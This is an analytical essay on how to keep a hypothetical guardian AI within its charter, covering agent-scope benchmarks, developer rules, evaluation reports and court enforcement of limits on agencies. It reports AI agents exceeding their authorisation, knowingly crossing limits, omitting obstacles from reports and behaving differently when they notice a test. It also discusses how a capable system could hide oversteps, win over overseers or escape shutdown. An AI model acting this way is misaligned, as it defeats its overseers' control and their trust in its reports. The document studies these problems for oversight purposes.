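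A written rule is an instruction, and instructions changed the models' verdicts unevenly in the experiments. None of these studies rewarded a model for reading a grant of power narrowly, so they don't show how well such training would work or whether it would carry over to new subjects. A trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe 100 acts that a charter authorises and 100 that it does not, including many for which a purposive reading and a literal one conflict. They would need both sets because a system that refused to act at all would score perfectly on the unauthorised acts while letting every dangerous DNA order through.

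Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system claims the power to do 98 of the authorised acts and 60 of the unauthorised ones before training, and 95 and 5 after it. It now reads its mandate much more narrowly, but it also hesitates over three more acts that it should perform. Referring those three to the overseers would only delay them, whereas silently dropping them might mean that an important order is never carried out. Trainers should therefore reward the system for asking in doubtful cases as well as for declining clearly unauthorised acts.

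The test cases would also have to vary in wording, number of surrounding clauses and strength of the arguments for acting, since each of these has changed a model's verdict in the experiments. Even then, a perfect score would show only that the system gives a narrow answer when asked about a power. It might still act on a broader reading in the middle of a task.

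## Do AI agents keep to the scope they are given?

An agent can exceed its mandate by misreading a limit or by knowingly crossing it. American agencies have done both. The CDC argued that its statute covered evictions, whereas the labour board in *Leedom* did not deny that it had broken its rule. Better drafting can prevent misreadings, but it does little to stop an agent that understands the limit and crosses it anyway.

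The experiments on legal interpretation measured only how models read. The guardian AI might correctly answer that its charter gives it no power to install monitoring software in laboratories, yet still install it halfway through an investigation, when nothing else seems likely to identify a suspect. An agent's scope is what somebody has authorised it to do in a given task, which is usually less than its tools allow. To test whether an agent keeps to its scope, researchers have to give it a task and some tools, record what it does, and compare its actions with what it was authorised to do.

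### What developers tell their models

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, lists controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the harm from an agent's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). For longer tasks, OpenAI wants an agreed scope that settles which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop for approval. But according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent with vague instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

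Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within what people have asked and authorised it to do. It also tells Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

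That last rule falls between the two tests that courts use, "not granted" and "not forbidden". An agent that follows it cannot treat silence as permission for a drastic act, but it does not need an express grant. It has to predict what its principal would say, and a guardian would have to predict what many governments would say at once.

The constitution also covers situations where an obstacle, such as a missing permission, stops Claude from finishing a task. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially wary of concluding that a boundary does not apply to the case at hand. It would rather Claude report that it cannot do the task than finish it by getting around a safeguard. This is sound advice for a guardian too, but a written rule is only evidence of what the developer wanted.

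### Doing more than the user authorised

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent went beyond its user's instructions. They turned these cases into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 test tasks. Each task consists of the user's request, the criteria for completing it, and a list of acts the request does not authorise. The agent receives the request but not the list.

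In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult an online forum. In the run that the researchers describe, the agent found the correct fix, but it also posted a reply containing sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. This exceeded its scope because the user had not given it permission to post.

The researchers left the unauthorised acts technically possible and made sure the agent could always finish its task without them. Another AI model played the user, answering only when the agent asked something and refusing any unauthorised act the agent proposed.

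Researchers tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. Across all 24 configurations, the agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3.

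Agents that completed their task had not always stayed within their scope, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorised act. Other agents overstepped and still failed. One agent, asked to find a target figure in its workspace, searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before finishing.

Most AI safety tests measure harm, so they would miss much of this overstepping. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised act directly harmed anyone's safety or privacy. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the act caused such harm and 20.8% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Act C, closing the unrelated AI project, would be an overstep without such harm.

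More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. If careless reading were the main problem, more reasoning should have helped, although an agent that reasons longer also has more time to find a justification.

The agents asked the user a question before finishing in about a third of the runs. They exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This is some support for clause 7 of the redrafted charter, which makes the system ask when the charter is unclear, but it is only a correlation. The link remained after the researchers allowed for model, harness, level of effort and subject area. But some tasks may have more obvious limits than others, and an obvious limit could both prompt a question and discourage agents from exceeding it. Researchers could test whether asking makes the difference by requiring a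 random half of the agents to ask first and comparing the two halves.

Even the agents that asked still overstepped in about one run in seven. Asking one question doesn't mean asking the right one.

### What happens when the scope is written down

Most users do not list what an agent may access or change. A developer who says "tidy up this folder" expects the agent to know not to delete the only copy of the company's passwords. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmless requests like this, with no planted traps. They count an act as overeager if the user did not explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it either changes something or reads sensitive data.

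While building their test, the researchers found that writing the permitted scope into the prompt gives misleading results. This is the obvious design, because scoring overstepping requires knowing exactly what the agent may do. But an agent that sees the scope can check each act against it instead of inferring the limit, which is easier than what users ask of it.

Qu and colleagues tested this with 76 pairs of scenarios that were identical except for the passage stating the scope. The table shows how often agents overstepped in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, with each of three models.

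| Model | Scope stated in the prompt | Scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Someone who tested only the first version would have concluded that GLM-4.6 never oversteps.

The same figures are somewhat reassuring for people drafting a guardian's mandate, because they would write the scope down. The low rates in the first column suggest that many oversteps by coding agents happen because the agent fails to guess an unstated limit, which better drafting can fix.

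The effect may be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they repeated one of the tests with a different random seed, the rate without a stated scope was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In their main set of 500 scenarios, where they also varied things like the wording of the request and the clutter in the folder, stating the scope changed the rate by only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. The stated scopes also covered one small job each, whereas a charter has to cover thousands of situations its drafters never saw.

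The software around the model mattered even more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, a framework that asks before it continues. A good score may therefore result from the permission controls that users set and be weak evidence about the model.

### When the task cannot be finished within scope

An agent in AuthorizationBench can always finish its task without overstepping. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks in which an agent tests the security of a client's website and can reach its goal only by breaking the client's limits. Each task states in ordinary language what the agent must leave alone. The right response is to try what the client allows, then stop and report failure.

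This design makes some violations easy to prove, because any agent that reaches the goal must have broken the rules. An agent that fails may also have broken them, so an AI judge read the complete record of each failed run and looked for forbidden acts. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found that its errors were mostly false alarms.

Caldwell and colleagues tested eight models. The best kept to its scope in 86.7% of runs and the worst in 34.4%. The researchers call the findings provisional and warn that the results overstate how often agents would break the rules in ordinary work, where a permitted route usually exists.

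The warning is weaker for a guardian, because its short list of powers would often leave it no permitted way to lower the risk. A maximiser under the redrafted charter faces the kind of situation in ScopeBench's tasks every day. Clause 6 lets the maximiser ask the overseers for another power, but it would count the wait and a possible refusal as added risk.

### Knowing the limit and crossing it

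In ScopeBench the agent knows the limit, so a breach is less likely to come from misreading it. Other tests also examine what the agent wrote to itself while it worked. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes simulated security tests run with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. The model sometimes judged an act out of scope and went ahead anyway, partly on the ground that nobody had expressly forbidden it. Souly and colleagues believe that some of this behaviour may have occurred because the model noticed that its surroundings were simulated, but they still find it concerning.

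An agent that reasons this way applies the prohibition test to itself, and acts A, B and C all pass that test under the original charter. Under the redraft, the system "has no other powers", which rules out this reasoning on paper. But that wording works only if the agent stops when it sees that it lacks a power.

Other models had overstepped in the institute's tests before Astra did. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested sometimes took an out-of-scope or expressly prohibited action in its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, attempted such actions in 12.6% of tests.

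OpenAI's own results for Astra look much better. It based one test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In that test Astra, without its usual safeguards, never exceeded its permissions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian-language news report. In the institute's simulations, however, Astra took unauthorised actions more often than Sol.

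Both results may be accurate, because a model can behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. OpenAI maintains in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But six days after publishing its safety assessment of the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

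### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In September it withheld the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised. OpenAI described a trade-off between persistence and staying in scope.

A trade-off between persistence and staying within scope could easily arise. Users want an agent that tries another way when the first one fails, particularly on a task that lasts for hours, but they won't have authorised some of those other ways. Training that rewards finished tasks will reward the agent for using these too, unless the trainers notice and penalise them. If they penalise too much, the agent gives up at the first obstacle, even when it has permission to get past it.

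This trade-off would be severe for a guardian. Its overseers would want it to persist against someone determined to release a pathogen, who would keep changing methods until one fell outside the guardian's powers. OpenAI could keep its model off the market while it worked on the problem, but withdrawing a guardian already in charge of pandemic defence might be much harder because it would leave the danger unattended.

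OpenAI has since released successors, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's assessment that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that involve working as an agent. So the later results show no clear improvement on the model the UK institute tested. The new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Clause 6 of the redrafted charter depends on the system reporting such obstacles, because it has most reason to exceed its powers when they are not enough to meet a danger.

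### What the overseers of a guardian could learn

These tests can show that an agent is unreliable, and they can be used to compare ways of limiting agents. They already give drafters reason to state the scope, make it easy for the agent to ask, and test the system on tasks it cannot finish within its powers.

Proving that a system will stay within its powers is much harder. If an agent oversteps with probability p on each task, the chance that it completes n tasks without overstepping is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 2,300, that chance is about 5% for 6,864 tasks, the size of the AuthorizationBench experiment. So even if every run had been clean, the researchers could not have confidently ruled out an overstep rate of 1 in 2,300. The redrafted charter allows 200 blocks a month, or 2,400 a year, so a guardian with a perfect score might still exceed its powers about once a year. That would be an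 excellent record for a coding assistant, but a guardian's one overstep might be act C.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in the test as it would at work. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, thezvi reports. A far more capable system would presumably recognise more tests. If it were a maximiser, it would have a reason to behave well in them, because after a bad result it could lose the powers it uses to lower the risk.

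Zhang and colleagues also gave each agent just five minutes, and they acknowledge that their tasks do not represent long assignments. A guardian would work for years, so it would have time to reach act B by small steps.

Zhang and colleagues count only the unauthorised acts that they listed in advance. As in the prohibition test, an agent that oversteps in some other way gets a clean score. For a guardian, testers could instead use the redrafted charter's short list of powers and count every act outside it as a violation.

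One such test could start after the system has used all 200 of its blocks for the month. Testers would send it a simulated order that is plainly dangerous. A system that keeps to its mandate would report the order to the overseers and leave it unblocked. Testers would need to run this many times, varying the evidence and the number of lives at stake, to find out whether the system would block a 201st order if enough lives were at stake.

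A second test would look for misuse of a power that the charter does grant, such as blocking laboratories' orders until they install the monitoring software. The testers would have to examine both which powers the system used and what it gained by blocking orders.

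## Who would enforce the limits on a guardian AI?

No amount of testing can rule out that a guardian AI will one day exceed its charter, so someone must be able to stop it. Stopping an agency usually takes a lawsuit. Someone must notice the overstep, a court must let that person sue, the ruling must come before the damage is done, the order must reach everyone affected, and the agency must obey. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

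### Noticing an overstep and being allowed to sue

Unlike an importer charged a tariff, a person under secret surveillance may not know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept foreigners' communications, because they often spoke to people it was likely to target. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they could not sue because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. This was almost impossible to show because the surveillance was secret.

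The rule that stopped them is called standing. A federal court hears a case only from someone who has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could repair. This keeps judges out of purely political disputes, but an unlawful act that harms everybody a little may leave nobody able to sue. Standing can be in doubt even when the sums are large. After the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the 1977 emergency law, he imposed a temporary 10% tariff under a different law. McLoone (2026), in *States Tell Fed. Circ. Downstream Tariff Costs Grant Standing*, reports that 24 states are trying to revive their claims against it by pointing to the costs they bore indirectly. Congress can also limit by statute who may sue, as it did in the Texas nuclear waste case.

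A guardian AI could do much without anyone noticing. If it watched laboratories through programs they already ran, they would not know to complain until somebody discovered it. Its charter could appoint an inspector who may challenge any measure without showing an injury. Companies that make synthetic DNA could also log every order the guardian blocks, since each block has to go through them, but that log would miss anything the guardian did without involving those companies.

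### A ruling in time

The first IEEPA tariffs took effect in February 2025. The Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, ruled against them that May, but a higher court let the government keep collecting them during the appeals. The Supreme Court struck them down on 20 February 2026. The Regulatory Review puts the amount collected by then at more than $200 billion. The government estimates about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. The larger figure may include other tariffs.

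The replacement tariff ended sooner because the law behind it allowed only 150 days. The trade court held the tariff unlawful on 7 May 2026, but an appeals court suspended that judgment, and the tariff expired in July with the appeal undecided (Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*). The time limit ended the tariff without anyone having to win a case. It did not stop the administration from imposing new tariffs under another section of the same law, and two companies are now suing over the more than $31 billion that the expired tariff raised (The Straits Times' *US companies sue for US$31 billion in tariff refunds*).

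A guardian AI could finish most measures before a judge had read the complaint, so review of any measure that is hard to reverse has to come before it takes effect.

### A remedy that reaches everyone

Until 2025, a single federal judge could block a government policy nationwide. President Trump had ordered officials to deny citizenship to babies born in the United States whose parents were there unlawfully or temporarily, and three judges blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that judges probably have no power to block a policy for everyone. A judge may give complete relief to the people who sued, but not to others. Justice Barrett reasoned that Congress gave federal courts the remedies that English courts used in 1789, and that these did not include orders protecting the whole public. The Court did not decide whether the citizenship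 order was lawful.

Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could now keep applying an unlawful policy to anyone who had not sued. The ruling still allowed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. Within two weeks, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of affected children and blocked the order for all of them.

The same question has held up the tariff refunds. Braumiller Law Group's *CAPE Phase 3 Set For October 6 After Data-Validation Delay* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court did not order any refunds. In April 2026, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered them for every importer, including those that had not sued, but suspended immediate compliance. The government appealed, arguing that *CASA* limits refunds to importers who went to court. It says it will obey orders that name particular importers. Eaton counters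 that his court alone hears these cases for the whole country, and that the Constitution requires import duties to be uniform.

Customs had paid back more than $115 billion by August, according to *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026). Thousands of importers, many of them small businesses or people who had bought goods online, were still waiting for refunds in November because of technical errors, missing paperwork or the lack of a lawyer. In October Eaton certified a class action for importers who had not sued, and in November their lawyers asked him to order automatic refunds. Customs pays only importers, so shoppers who paid higher prices depend on companies to pass the money on.

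If the guardian wrongly installed monitoring software in 10,000 laboratories and three of them objected, a remedy on the *CASA* model, which covers only the challengers, would leave it running in the other 9,997. The best argument for *CASA* is that, without it, a challenger could pick the friendliest of 94 federal districts and stop a national policy there. That problem does not arise if one body interprets the charter, so its ruling that a measure exceeds the guardian's powers should end the measure everywhere.

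### Whether anyone obeys

In *The Federalist* No. 78 (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed federal courts as the least dangerous branch of government. The President would command the army and Congress would control the money, while judges would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". They would need the executive's help even to carry out their rulings. Federal courts still need that help, because the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department.

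As a last resort, a judge can hold someone who disobeys an order in contempt, which can lead to fines or jail. Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, studied how this works against federal agencies, using court opinions, almost all from after 1945, and the docket sheets of lawsuits since about 1990. The dockets showed more than 1,400 suits with a contempt motion or similar proceeding against an agency or official, about one a week. He identified 82 suits in which a court found contempt, 67 from the opinions and 15 more from the dockets.

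Penalties almost never took effect. The 13 times judges tried to fine an agency, higher courts or other supervising bodies consistently blocked the fines, sometimes only hours before they took effect, except for three tiny fines that nobody appealed. Judges occasionally fined officials personally for following agency policy, but never in a way likely to strain an agency's budget. Higher courts also kept officials out of jail. In 1951, when high officials were in contempt over shares in a shipping company, the Supreme Court put off enforcement, and the family that had won the shares settled for half of them. Justice Jackson noted that four years earlier the Court had backed a $2.8 million fine against a miners' union for disobeying a court order.

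Judges hold back partly because they cannot tell whether an agency's excuses are genuine, and partly because a rushed decision could hurt the public. One judge said at a hearing that he did not "exactly know how to hold the FDA in contempt". Parrillo concludes that contempt findings still deter officials, because they and the people around them share a strong norm that officials obey courts, and those found to have broken it are shamed. He quotes a report that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the threat of contempt personally "even though the threat is not real".

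His evidence ends before 2018. Baude, Bray and Levy (2026), in *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis*, describe a norm of compliance under strain. They cite a July 2025 *Washington Post* count in which the second Trump administration was accused of defying or frustrating court oversight in 57 of the 165 lawsuits it had lost, and they think the accusations are broadly right. But although officials had insisted that Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a man wrongly deported to El Salvador, was never coming back, they brought him back in June 2025. The government also maintains that it has always complied with court orders, so it at least concedes that it should.

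Most of the disobedience Parrillo describes came after courts ordered agencies to act. Orders to stop cause less trouble. Blocking a guardian AI's measure before it starts should likewise be easier than making the guardian undo it, because undoing it requires the guardian's cooperation.

### The principal's own tools

Without waiting for a court, Congress can take a power back from an agency or refuse to fund the use of that power, and the President can dismiss many of the officials who misuse it.

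*INS v. Chadha* (1983) made it harder for Congress to take back powers it had granted. Congress used to attach a legislative veto to some of these powers, which let one or both houses cancel a particular use of the power by a vote. The House of Representatives used one to cancel an immigration judge's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which needs the approval of both houses and then goes to the President to sign or veto. The National Emergencies Act had let the two houses end an emergency without the President's agreement, but Congress amended it in 1985 so that the President could veto their decision.

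The dispute over a border wall shows how this weakened Congress. In 2019 Congress approved $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion President Trump had requested for barriers on the Mexican border. He declared an emergency so that he could take another $3.6 billion from military construction. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Trump got around the spending limit by using other money, and he could veto the attempt to take away the power that let him do so.

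A guardian's overseers can avoid the second of those failures by giving the system no say. The redrafted charter goes further by lapsing after two years unless the overseers renew it, so anyone who wants the power to continue has to assemble a majority. The overseers could also ration computing power, the nearest equivalent to an agency's budget, if they ran the data centres. Dismissing the guardian would mean replacing it, and if no replacement were ready, they would have to choose between keeping a guardian they distrusted and having none.

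### What would deter a maximiser?

Shame and fines would mean nothing to a maximiser. Losing its powers would, because its score depends on what it can do. On the invented figures used earlier, the risk of a release is 1% with no guardian, 0.9% when it blocks suspicious DNA orders (act A), and 0.5% once it also installs monitoring software in every laboratory (act B). Suppose it installs the software without authority and the overseers catch it with probability q. If they then withdraw all its powers, the risk returns to 1%. The expected risk, in per cent, is

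0.5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 0.5 + 0.5q.

That is below 0.9 whenever q is below 0.8, so to deter act B, the overseers would have to catch the system and carry out their threat at least four times in five. Act C, closing an unrelated AI project, lowers the risk only from 0.5% to 0.49%, so a 2% chance of losing everything would be enough to deter it.

Now suppose the overseers only remove the software when they find it, which returns the risk to 0.9%. The expected risk is then below 0.9% for any q below 1, so the system loses nothing by trying. The tariff refunds are weak in a similar way, because a government that has to return unlawful duties with interest ends up only a little worse off than if it had never charged them.

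The harsher penalty, withdrawing every power after act B, would raise the risk from 0.5% to 1%, or 5,000 more deaths on average for a pathogen that kills a million people. The overseers would probably relent, much as judges do with agencies, so the threat is hard to believe. A smaller penalty, such as halving the monthly number of blocks for a while, would be more credible but deter less. The system could also lower q by hiding what it does. Making the overstep impossible, or at least making the system wait, is therefore better than threatening a penalty.

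### Enforcement from outside

Withholding access from the guardian limits what it can do without anyone having to detect violations or threaten penalties. The guardian could have a single connection to the companies that make DNA, and their software could accept only one command from it, to block an order for up to 14 days, with a limit of 200 blocks a month. It would hold no passwords for laboratories' computers, so it could not install anything on them. This works as long as the software has no exploitable flaw and nobody gives the guardian more access.

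Shutdown works only if the system doesn't interfere with the switch, and approval before action depends on the people who approve. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including messages and a trip to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

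One group of users approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Questions put to each user | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked |
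|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who set rules in advance blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, their rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided every time. It was also about 15 points lower than the AI reviewer's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules people wrote explain much of the result. Of the 140, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later, when people usually said yes. Every action involving private data was an overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything legitimate, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

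The AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, but people still approved almost half of them. Even a reviewer that catches every overreaching action may therefore fail to prevent some, because the user can still approve them.

The experiment has limits. Nothing real was at stake, the four categories were coarse, and the groups were not fully random because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. Users may also have wanted some of the extra actions, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Once a user approves an action, it is authorised, so a mandate can grow by consent. The redrafted charter relies heavily on the AI asking for approval, and its overseers would face requests from a system far more persuasive than a pop-up window. They could not be persuaded to let it close laboratories, though, because the charter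 bans that and no vote can lift the ban.

### Enforcement from inside

The other approach is to build a system that treats its limits as binding even when nobody can enforce them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes this for AI agents in general. The agents would be loyal to the people they serve but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially worried about AI agents in government. An official who receives an illegal order can refuse it, resign or tell a journalist, and a state that replaces its officials with obedient machines loses that protection. The paper also calls for the law to place duties directly on AI agents, which need not involve giving them the rights of persons.

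AI systems cannot currently bear legal duties, as Kolt and colleagues note, but developers can build them to act as if they did. Developers can rely on technical measures or legal sanctions to secure compliance, and they can aim for a formal guarantee or only a high probability. With today's language models, no one can offer more than a high probability.

Inside enforcement resembles the norm of obeying courts, which Parrillo found to be the main reason agencies comply. But thousands of officials hold that norm, and if one of them abandons it, others can refuse to go along. A guardian might be many copies of one model, so a flaw in one copy would be in all of them. It also has no profession or neighbours whose opinion it might fear.

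Following the law is also a looser limit than keeping to a mandate, because most law prohibits certain acts and permits the rest. A guardian could lawfully hamper an AI project, for instance by persuading the project's suppliers to drop it. A requirement to follow the law would rule that out only if the charter were law and the guardian treated every power the charter did not grant as forbidden.

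### When the system is stronger than its overseers

The main objection to legal limits on a guardian AI is that nobody could enforce them against a system more capable than all its enforcers. It could find a flaw in the access software, win over its overseers, or copy itself somewhere the off switch does not reach. A government's executive branch is also stronger than the courts and usually obeys them, but its members would have to agree to disobey together, while a single AI system would not need anyone's agreement.

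One reply is that people can set the limits while they are still stronger than the system, and never give it access to anything beyond them. This assumes that the designers can foresee how a more capable system might gain power, and that nobody will relax the limits in a crisis. It also assumes that a system weak enough to control can do the job. That is plausible for screening DNA orders, but much less so for the night-watchman's job of stopping anyone from building a rival superintelligence.

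Another answer is to have several AI systems check one another. If three reviewers each miss an overstep 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a blind spot, perhaps because one company trained them all on similar data, they all miss it with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5%. Adding reviewers barely changes that figure. The approach also assumes that no system is much stronger than the rest, that they do not collude, and that they have different goals. Three systems that all minimised the risk of a release would all approve act B.

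The remaining reply is that a system that has internalised its limits does not need to be forced to obey them. Only this reply would still hold once the system had become more powerful than everyone else. It assumes that training produces the norm itself, not just good behaviour under observation, and that the norm survives new situations and later retraining. Overseers can test these assumptions only while the outside limits still work, so they have reason to start with a weak system that has few powers, and to increase its capability and powers slowly. At some point, they would still have to decide to rely on a norm they had never seen fully tested.

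### Acts B and C, step by step

| Step | Act B: monitoring software in every laboratory | Act C: closing an unrelated AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Easy, unless the system hides the software | Easy, unless it slows the project indirectly |
| Standing | Each laboratory could object, but staff and customers might not be able to | The project's owner could object, but people who would have benefited from it could not |
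| Ruling in time | Possible only if installation pauses at the first objection | Too late once the staff have left |
| Remedy | Removal everywhere, though the system keeps the data it has collected | Reopening, though the lost time is gone |
| Obedience | The system must remove software that it believes saves lives | The system must tolerate a project that it believes is dangerous |

Suppose the system installs the software in 500 laboratories a week. It would reach all 10,000 in 20 weeks, but a case as slow as the tariff litigation would take a year. If the first objection suspended the measure and the overseers answered in three days, only a few hundred laboratories would be affected.

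Act C addresses a danger ten years away, so it can wait for approval. Any later remedy would be poor. The following clause, also invented, would cover both acts.

> A measure this charter does not name has no effect until the overseers approve it. Anyone it affects may object, and so may a public inspector, who need not show an injury. An objection suspends the measure. If the overseers find that the measure exceeds this charter, it ends everywhere, and the system loses half its monthly blocks for three months.

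The clause would do little if the guardian persuaded a government to close the AI project. Whether anyone could challenge that closure would depend on the country's courts.
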